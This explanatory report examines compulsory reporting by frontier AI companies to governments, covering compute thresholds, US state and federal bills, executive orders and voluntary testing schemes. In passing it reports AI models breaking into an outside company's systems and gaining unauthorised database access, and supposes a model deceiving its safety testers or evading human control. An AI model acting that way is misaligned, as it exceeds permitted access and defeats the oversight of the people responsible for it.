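# Government Visibility into Frontier AI Companies: The Case for Compulsory Reporting and Its Limits

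## What is frontier AI development, and who can see it?

Frontier AI development means building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models of their time. A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, which computers adjust over weeks or months of training until the model predicts text, code and images well. The trained model can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Few organisations can afford to make one. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, counted "roughly five frontier labs" in June 2026. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

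Governments mostly see frontier AI development from outside. To learn what a company is building, how dangerous it might be and what the company's own staff already do with it, an official can read what the company publishes, try the product once it is on sale, or ask the company. A government's knowledge of these matters is called visibility. Compulsory reporting is meant to secure it by legally requiring frontier developers (the companies that train frontier models) to tell an authority what they are doing.

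The boundary of frontier AI is not settled. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) used the term for foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Foundation models learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control by deception. The definition includes models that nobody has tested yet, because many precautions have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. The paper conceded that this definition was too imprecise for regulators to use, and suggested the amount of computation used in training as a first approximation.

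### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For language models of the usual design, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from what happens each time the model processes a token. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Learning from the error means working backwards through the same parameters, which takes about four more. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

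C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose the developer has 16,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and achieves 40 per cent of that speed in practice. The cluster then performs 6.4 × 10^18 operations a second and finishes in about 65 days. An outsider can reverse this calculation to estimate the compute from the number of chips and the length of the run, without knowing anything about the model. But companies often keep those figures secret too.

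Some models use only part of their parameters for any one token, so N in the formula should count only the active parameters. The formula also leaves out the failed runs and small experiments that came first, and at least some of the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A law has to say which of these count. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER bill in the US Congress counts the original run plus any later "substantial modification", and sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, nearly three times the figure calculated above. Compute is also only a proxy for capability. Anderljung and colleagues noted that better data and better algorithms can also produce a leading model.

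### One model, from plan to release

When planning that 400-billion-parameter model, the developer picks its size, collects the data and reserves the chips. It also uses scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier models, to forecast how well the new model should predict text given its size, data and compute. An outsider may notice a data centre being built or read about a large chip order, but neither shows what the chips will train.

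During a training run, the company's engineers watch the prediction error fall and test saved copies of the partly trained model. They know almost exactly how much compute the run uses. If the chips belong to a cloud provider, the provider knows how many are busy and who is paying for them. Hardly anyone else can observe anything useful. Other large computing jobs also draw a great deal of electricity, so high power use is not enough to identify a training run.

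Next the developer trains the model further, to follow some instructions and refuse others, and tests it for dangerous abilities. The developer learns most about the risks at this stage. Anderljung and colleagues put unexpected capabilities first among the problems of regulating frontier AI, because a model may have a dangerous ability that its developer has not thought to test for. This limits any reporting law, since a company cannot report what it has not found. Outsiders see this stage only if the developer invites them to test the model or publishes its results.

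Internal deployment, in which a developer's own staff use a model, often begins before release. The model may write the company's code or help with its research, and the company holds the logs. Anderljung and colleagues observed in 2023 that such use blurs the line between developing a model and deploying it, and that a company might never release some models, using them instead to develop other products. As an example of how long a model can go unannounced, they cited Gopher, a DeepMind language model that beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on a wide range of tests. DeepMind announced Gopher in December 2021, but its model card, the technical description that accompanies a model, suggests that development had ended a year earlier. Gopher was not dangerous, but the same delay would matter much more for a model that can break into computer networks.

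After a model's public release, anyone with an account can test it. A developer can also restrict the release, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model in April 2026. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, the model's reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities led the White House to consider reviewing such models before deployment. Even after a full release, only the developer has the records of how customers use the model and the test results it chose not to publish.

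Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are the exception. Outsiders can examine the model's internals, but the developer can't see how they use it. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted copies on several websites for anyone to download, against Meta's terms.

*The Closing Window*, an August 2026 paper on how governments might keep the ability to restrain AI, warned that this lack of visibility could let a company train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed. It is hard to believe that officials would not know about a model on public sale. But they are likely to be unaware of a model that is still in training, or that only the company's staff use, where no law or agreement requires the company to disclose it.

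### Publishing, reporting, testing and permission

Arguments about "oversight" or "transparency" for AI tend to run together four arrangements that work quite differently.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, which describes how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Researchers, journalists and customers can check the company's conduct against the framework. But competitors and foreign intelligence services can read it too, so the company has good reason to keep it general, and CSIS notes that developers may publish such documents in redacted form.

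Confidential reporting sends information only to an authority. New York's law, for example, exempts notices of dangerous events from the state's public records law (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). Even other governments may not see these notices, so *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) looks for a secure channel through which states could exchange such reports. Confidentiality lets a company tell an official what it would never put on its website, but the public has to trust the official to read the information and act on it.

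Tester access lets someone outside the company examine the model directly instead of taking the developer's word for what it can do. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this under voluntary agreements with five companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the proposed SAFE AI Act would go much further by placing government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment. However, an evaluator with a week's access to one model learns a lot about that model but very little about the company's plans for the next one or what its staff are doing with the current one.

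All of these leave the company free to go ahead. But under a permission requirement, or licensing, the developer must wait until an authority agrees. Drug makers, airlines and banks already operate under such rules. The MONITOR bill in the US Senate would apply them to advanced AI by requiring approval before release.

The differences matter because an objection to one arrangement may not apply to another. The concern that officials will delay useful products for months is a reason to oppose licensing, but hardly a reason to oppose a confidential form that a company files while it continues working. A stronger objection to the form is that officials might leak trade secrets. Licensing depends on information, since an authority needs to know about a model to have a sensible basis for approving it, but a government can require reports without requiring licenses.

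### Where the proposal came from

Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic made an early, modest case for government monitoring in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They argued that governments should measure AI much as they measure inflation or road traffic, by following research papers and scores on standard tests and by examining products already in use. Their precedent was a 2019 study in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Companies would not have had to hand over anything. According to a footnote, governments would seek no more than "the information a standard customer could expect to get".

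On those terms, a government would have first learned of the 400-billion-parameter model on the day it went on sale. It might have anticipated the model's general abilities, since Whittlestone and Clark pointed out that published scaling laws give anyone a rough idea of what unbuilt systems will be able to do, but it would have known nothing about that particular model. They also predicted that if governments did not build up this capacity, the information gap between state and industry would widen, new systems would catch policymakers by surprise, and lawmaking would be hurried and ill-informed.

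Two years later, *Frontier AI Regulation* extended the proposal to what happens inside companies. Whittlestone wrote it with 23 co-authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper argued that regulation beginning at the point of sale would come too late, because serious risks could arise while a company was still developing a model. It proposed three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting requirements to give regulators visibility, and some means of making developers comply with the standards.

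Anderljung and colleagues listed several ways a government could gain visibility into frontier AI development, which it could combine. It could encourage voluntary disclosure, make disclosure compulsory, audit the companies, or protect employees who report dangers. Their example of compulsory disclosure was the US securities law of 1934, under which companies file annual and quarterly financial reports, though the same footnote also cites work on the failings of mandatory disclosure. They also worried about what would happen to the information once collected, and advised regulators to collect only what they clearly needed and share it with few people.

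They thought governments could consider increasing visibility through reporting straight away, whereas licensing made sense only for the highest-risk activities and could have placed an excessive burden on developers in 2023. Reporting thus entered the debate as the less burdensome measure, which a government could adopt before anyone had settled how dangerous the models were.

### The laws and bills in December 2026

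California legislators first passed SB 1047, whose requirements included being able to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The state laws that followed require less, and CSIS finds that the bills that succeeded were those closest to what the companies already did.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, but Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs released an outline of the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). That bill has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a statement carried by Targeted News Service.

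| Instrument | Jurisdiction | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) | California | Signed September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) | New York | Signed December 2025 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; registration open |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Signed July 2026 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
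| AI Act | European Union | Enacted June 2024 | In force; duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 |
| Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models | European Union | Published July 2025 | In use as a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act |
| AI Basic Act | South Korea | Passed December 2024 | In force since January 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | United States, House | Introduced July 2026 | Not law; revised version released |
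| MONITOR Act | United States, Senate | Announced 3 December 2026 | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of AI Act) | United States, House | Outline released 19 November 2026 | Discussion draft |

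## Why should governments be told what frontier companies are building?

The argument for making companies tell governments about their models has five premises:

1. Developers learn what a new model can do before anyone else does.
2. Some of what models can do bears on public safety.
3. Governments can take protective steps that companies cannot.
4. Companies have reasons to keep quiet.
5. Early notice leaves time to act.

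Four of these arguments support the claim that governments ought to know what frontier companies are building. Only the companies' reasons for keeping quiet support making reporting compulsory, because a reporting law would be unnecessary if companies reliably told officials everything important.

### Three cases in which companies knew first

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement in April 2026. Such internal use typically lasts weeks or months. Anthropic's researchers later used the model to look for weaknesses in cryptography, and *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two results. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand attacks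 by quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

OpenAI has given more exact dates for one of its own models. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presented a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, a question open for roughly 90 years. An unreleased model had found the proof. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), by 1 September OpenAI had noticed a "step change" in the model's performance and had heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. It set the model to work on all the prize problems still open and had the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, after about 88 hours.

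A month later OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that they fell into 372 groups, from about 4,000 problems the company had tried. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said that the average result took computing power equal to roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and that the company was still "working to responsibly release" the model. So on 6 October, at least five weeks after OpenAI's staff knew they had something new, the public could read the model's proofs but could not use the model on other problems.

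In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had already told the US government, but they did not tell the public which systems the weaknesses affect, how they found them or exactly when. VandeHei (2026) reports that in the summer the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, privately told CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for code-breaking and communications security, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. According to that report, they had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

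These cases show that developers know first, but how far ahead they are is less clear. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had spent almost a year on the Navier–Stokes problem using AI tools, mainly OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison recounts that they had their breakthrough on 15 August, three weeks before the internal model finished. Patient experts with an earlier model had therefore got a long way by themselves. But OpenAI knew, and they did not, that a machine could now do such work in under four days.

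Whether that matters for public safety depends on the ability. A proof about fluids endangers nobody, but encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. An official who heard in early September that a company's internal model had become much better at mathematics would therefore have had good reason to ask whether it could break encryption. The link was foreseeable, since *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) had already included evidence that a model could compromise cryptographic systems among its examples of what developers might report. The three cases support the premise for computer security, but they provide no evidence about biological weapons or models escaping human control, so a supporter of reporting needs other evidence for those risks.

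### What a government can add, and how much time it needs

On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics designed to resist quantum computers. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the agency told them to list the algorithms they rely on and identify the equipment they cannot update. From 1 January, new purchases for those systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. An earlier executive order had already moved the deadline for the whole federal government from 2035 to 2030. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also issued advice.

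Anthropic and OpenAI could not have done most of this. They can move their own systems, which they now plan to do in the first half of 2027, restrict access to their findings and urge everyone else to hurry, but they cannot set a deadline for a federal agency. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law, makes a similar point. It lists what the US government has and no company can replicate: classified intelligence, expertise in defending against cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear attack, secure computing facilities, and the ability to coordinate with other countries. If a developer discovers that its model gives useful advice on making a nerve agent, it will not know whether anybody dangerous is looking for such advice, but an intelligence agency might.

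Companies also gave much of the warning, though. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the early reactions, including a joint call by Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cloudflare and others to adopt the new encryption "as soon as possible". So governments are irreplaceable when protection needs orders, deadlines or secret intelligence, but much less so when it needs publicity and repairs.

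How much early notice is worth depends on how long protection takes. Count in months from the discovery of a weakness. Let D be the delay before defenders start replacing the vulnerable systems, R the time that replacement takes, and A the time until an adversary can carry out the same attack. The systems are then open to attack for

E = max(0, D + R − A)

months. Suppose that replacement takes 36 months and the adversary needs 18. If defenders start at once, they are exposed for 18 months, and if they start six months late, for 24. Notice shortens the exposure month for month without ending it. Now suppose that the weakness is a software bug which a vendor can patch in two weeks. In that case, six weeks' warning, the least that Anthropic could have given about Mythos Preview, is ample. The figures are invented, and A is the one nobody knows. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic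 issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies put the time left to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks at months.

Even immediate notice comes too late to protect some secrets. The NSA advisory that Tsai quotes warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, and new encryption cannot protect messages they have already copied.

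D also has two parts, the time until the government hears and the time from then until it tells the people who must act. If VandeHei's dates are right, officials knew months before the operators of vulnerable systems did, although the NSA went public sooner than the companies had expected. Even then, the NSA withheld the details. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that people then speculated online that the most common kinds of encryption were completely broken, or that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. There were good reasons for secrecy, since a description of the weakness would also help an attacker. But a report that reaches only an intelligence agency protects other people only if the agency acts on it.

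### Reasons to keep quiet

Kolt and colleagues give four reasons why a developer might not want to report. Competitors could learn its trade secrets. News of an accident or a dangerous ability could damage its reputation. What it discloses could be used against it in court. And it may not want to take these risks if its rivals don't. A law addresses this last concern better than an appeal to conscience, because it binds the rivals too. Legal liability is harder to deal with, since some developers may test less thoroughly for safety if they have to disclose the results. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting companies from liability that arises from their reports, as some environmental and financial rules do.

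Companies also have reasons to disclose what they are building. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both firms as trying to impress Wall Street before going public while assuring governments that their models are not unacceptably risky. In the same week, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest cybersecurity abilities. The announcement was probably part candour and part advertising, since investors value powerful abilities even when they are dangerous.

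The concern is therefore that companies will disclose selectively. A company gains something by announcing a powerful model, but very little by announcing that a safeguard failed or that its staff skipped a test. It may still admit a failure after the fact. OpenAI said in August that it could have reacted sooner to its models' July intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but by then another company had already been the victim.

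The cryptography case is weak evidence for making reporting compulsory, because the companies chose to go to the government. The flaw was also unusually easy to disclose, since it lay in mathematics that everyone uses, nobody could blame OpenAI or Anthropic for it, and both companies depend on the same encryption as their customers. A company that caught its own model deceiving its safety testers would find it much harder to tell the government. The case does show that confidential disclosure can work and that officials acted on what they were told.

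### What reporting is supposed to achieve

Kolt and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, set three goals for reporting. The simplest is awareness of risk. Developers, officials and independent experts need to know when and how models fail, but public AI incident databases mostly record harm that released systems have already done. They leave out near misses and dangers a company has found before anyone was hurt.

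Reporting should also improve safety practices across the industry. A developer that learns of a hazard from a competitor's report can change its safety framework before running into the same problem, and a careless developer has a reason to take its tests more seriously if it expects outsiders to examine the results. To prevent free-riding, Kolt and colleagues propose sharing reports only with developers that contribute them. Descriptions of how a company builds its models would go only to the government.

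The remaining goal is regulatory visibility. Officials who understand the technology can choose sensible aims for regulation and deal with the risks that governments are best placed to handle. Kolt and colleagues give an example of officials being caught off guard: early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models.

One report will rarely serve all three goals. The disclosure to the NSA gave the government visibility, but other developers could learn almost nothing from it about how to test their own models. The three goals also don't justify a law by themselves, and Kolt and colleagues describe both a voluntary and a regulatory way to implement their scheme.

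The case for a law in particular rests more on what *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, calls an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that a government that regulates early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. California's SB 53 is an attempt to escape this dilemma. It lets companies design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the evidence behind these, which public bodies can check. Legislators can then use the reports to judge whether they need to do more.

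The idea goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested in 2024. It found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry and recommended policies that generate evidence. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both the California and Carnegie reports, so the two are not independent. The Carnegie report's contributors also include people who have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI. The reasoning is still sound. If the severe risks turn out to be small, companies will have done some paperwork and given up some secrecy, and their reports may help to show that stricter rules are unnecessary. If the risks are large, a reporting law will let legislators find out earlier.

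Compulsory reporting still requires someone to decide which companies must report, and what, before knowing which facts will matter. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that California's first choices on such questions will shape how it manages risk for years. Companies can also report only what they have found, so reassuring reports might mean that the models are safe or that nobody ran the right test.

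### The case against

Opponents can point out that frontier companies sell what they build, so thousands of outsiders are probing a model within weeks or months of its completion. For Mythos Preview, that gap was at least six weeks. Hearing about a model six weeks earlier will not help a ministry much if it needs half a year to form a committee. Whittlestone and Clark also thought in 2021 that governments could learn a great deal from products and published research alone.

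Testing released products seems to tell governments enough about models with ordinary abilities, but not about more capable ones. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and may keep the strongest abilities for selected users, so a released product does not show everything the underlying model can do. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI are now adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to attack widely used cryptography. If those safeguards work, a customer who tests the product should find less than the companies did. Some of the most important uses of AI also never become products. OpenAI says that policymakers have "limited visibility" into recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the development of AI, and wants outside assessors to examine highly capable internal deployments periodically. It is reasonable to believe OpenAI about this, since it would have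 to submit to such checks itself.

Critics also object that the gravest dangers are speculative. A bill analysis from the California State Assembly summarises their view that the evidence is too limited to justify regulation and that premature safeguards could stifle innovation. Bommasani and colleagues, who favour more transparency, concede that experts disagree about how likely the severe risks are. The critics' position has since weakened. The Carnegie report points out that models have now found and exploited unknown flaws in software and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, which people used to discuss as hypothetical. But that is evidence about hacking. An AI-assisted pandemic and a model that nobody can shut down remain projections. The companies themselves say that even the new weaknesses in encryption pose no immediate threat.

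This kind of uncertainty is a stronger argument against a ban than against a reporting requirement. A government that does not know whether a danger is real has a reason to ask the people best placed to find out. The critics' case would be stronger if reporting were expensive, or if officials used early, ambiguous test results to justify heavy rules, so their worry is mainly about what governments do with the information.

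Governments may do nothing with the reports they receive. Kolt and colleagues say that a government body receiving reports needs to keep them secure, understand them, have the resources and legal authority to respond, and be independent enough to act impartially. They say governments have yet to develop this capacity. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger regulation, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that if the federal government learns of an imminent catastrophe, its experts will need emergency powers to respond, and that SB 53 has no provision for an emergency response.

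The cryptography case only partly answers this objection. The NSA understood what it was told and had people it could instruct. But few agencies know nearly as much about their subject as the NSA knows about codes, and VandeHei thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to attack-test the leading models. The NSA is also not a neutral recipient, because an agency that breaks codes may see a weakness as something to use. A developer with alarming results in biology would need to report to another body, and it is unclear whether that body could use the report. OpenAI wants Congress to build up CAISI's expertise and funding before giving it major new duties, which is sensible but would also delay those duties.

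Finally, opponents can argue that reporting is the first step towards control. Once officials know about a model, they will want a say in it, and a reporting requirement will turn into a requirement to get approval. VandeHei's account supports this argument. He writes that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause their work on encryption after they reported their progress, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. He adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". The NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. In their joint statement, the companies did not announce a pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

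Supporters of reporting disagree about whether government control would be a bad thing. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants officials to be able to act on what they learn, and VandeHei calls the government's conduct "smart, proactive thinking". OpenAI proposes something between reporting and control. Its blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, but CAISI could only recommend changes, and a developer could release its model without penalty if the evaluation ran late. As a kind of trade, the federal law would override state laws on the same risks. A later Congress could give CAISI the power to block releases, and the staff and procedures would already be in place.

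Opponents are right that information leads to pressure. But if VandeHei's account is accurate, the pressure came without any reporting law, through private conversations that the public learned about months later. A statute could at least specify what officials may do with a report and give companies a way to appeal.

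## How much can governments learn without a reporting law?

Since 2023 the US government has tried several ways of learning about frontier models without a new act of Congress. It demanded reports under an old defence law, signed testing agreements, set up a confidential review of models before release, and got six companies to sign a safety accord. The companies also publish a good deal themselves. If officials could learn enough from these sources, a reporting law would add paperwork but little useful information.

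### A reporting duty under an old law

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at dangerous tasks such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. An executive order cannot create a duty to report by itself, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand reports and inspect records to check that American industry can support the country's defence.

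On 26 January 2024 the department sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified as building or planning such models. In September it proposed a permanent version in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, a company would have had to email the department's Bureau of Industry and Security if it was doing either of these things, or planned to within six months:

- training a model with more than 10^26 operations
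- acquiring a computing cluster with very fast internal connections and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second

A cluster of that size, working at 40 per cent of its peak, would reach the training threshold in

10^26 / (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 29 days. So the bureau would have heard about any cluster able to train a reportable model in a month, even if its owner was using it for something else. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would have escaped, since it took 3.6 × 10^25 operations on chips with a combined peak of 1.6 × 10^19. The bureau believed in 2024 that its training threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use, and it expected between zero and 15 companies to qualify.

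After receiving the email, the bureau would have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. The answers would have had to cover the company's current and planned training, who held the model's weights and how the company protected them, the results of its red-team tests (structured attempts to find a model's flaws), and anything else relevant to safety or national security. A company with nothing more to declare would have had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters. Without these confirmations, officials could not have known whether a silent company had stopped training large models or just stopped replying.

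The bureau estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours for each of 15 companies. That is two months' work for one employee. Agencies have a reason to estimate low, but even several times as many hours would be a small burden for a company that can afford such a cluster.

The reporting duty would have given officials more information, and earlier, than any later arrangement, because companies had to declare large training runs while still planning them. Its legal basis was weaker. The bureau justified its questions about biological weapons and self-replicating models by arguing that the defence industry would come to depend on AI and had to prepare for enemies who used it. A company might well have challenged in court whether a law about industrial supplies extended that far. But President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research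 Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, a little over four months after the proposal appeared. A later president could revive the duty, since the Defense Production Act remains available, but a successor could also drop it again.

### Testing by invitation

The Commerce Department has also tested models with the companies' consent. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. In May 2026 the department added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on voluntary access to test frontier models.

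Such testing lasts only as long as everyone involved keeps agreeing to it. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not cover every frontier company and made no provision for telling the public about the tests. The government can also lose interest. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the administration reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to stop issuing public reports of its assessments. Days earlier, the president had signed an order on frontier models that gave CAISI no role, as Axios' *AI+ Government* noted.

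### Thirty days' access

The order was Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measure how well a model can attack or defend computer systems. The director of the NSA would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

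In the same 60 days, officials had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company could ask whether a model still in development was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early. Semafor reported in *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) that an earlier version of the order allowed 90 days for the review.

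The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, not to the public, so officials may see a model well before it goes on sale. But they have no set time with a model that a company keeps for its own staff, because there is no release date to count back from. The benchmark also measures only cyber abilities, so the NSA cannot use it to learn whether a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus.

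The White House finished the framework in early August but decided to share the details only with participating companies instead of publishing them, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the large companies at the White House meeting on 4 August accepted this, but smaller ones objected. Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from leaks. People briefed on the meetings told Axios, for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), that the framework excludes open-weight models and applies only to closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

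Even the participating companies are largely relying on memory of the rules, because officials did not let them scan or photograph the final document, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The document also had no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before their release, although OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face weeks earlier.

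Some of this secrecy is defensible, since a published test is easier to prepare for and attackers may learn from it what to look for. De Mooy accepts that the technical methods should stay classified, but she points out that export-control rules have long combined secret assessments with public thresholds, such as the key length at which encryption software needs a licence. With a public threshold for AI models, a developer could work out whether its model was covered before it finished training, instead of having to ask the NSA as it does now.

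### How voluntary is it?

Companies can legally refuse to take part. The order explicitly does not create mandatory licensing or preclearance, and the law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, adds that it creates no new civil liability. But another firm, Ropes & Gray, warned its clients that voluntary schemes with wide participation tend to become expected practice, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure.

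Events soon gave the prediction some support. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Anthropic complied by switching off both models for every customer. The government used an export control, which required no new AI law. De Mooy says the shutdown lasted 19 days. She also cites a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and thinks companies are probably calculating that resisting would hurt them more than complying. In May, people at the leading companies had told Axios that they were cooperating with the White House, and *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described the companies as wanting to avoid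 "more draconian steps".

The shutdown shows that the government can badly hurt a company without a licensing law, but not that officials punished Anthropic for refusing to take part in the review. The framework did not yet exist, Anthropic already had a testing agreement, and the government was reportedly concerned about a way of bypassing the models' safeguards. If anything, the episode suggests that cooperating gives a company little protection. Anthropic objected to the procedure. In a statement quoted in Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*, it supported letting the government block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent process set out in statute.

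Executive Order 14409 is therefore formally voluntary, but only partly so in practice. Officials may well get more information through pressure than through a simple request. But what they learn then depends on who is in office and what they think to ask, and Congress has no published rules to judge the result against.

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, as did Elon Musk for xAI, in whose place later White House statements list SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that the signatories said they should establish:

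1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into outside systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

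Under the accord, reports go to the company's own board. None of its four layers requires anyone to send them to the government, so the accord gives governments very little visibility. It may still improve safety, since directors who have read an auditor's warning cannot easily claim they didn't know. It should also produce documents that an authority could later demand.

The accord creates no legal duties, though it allows that legislation might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

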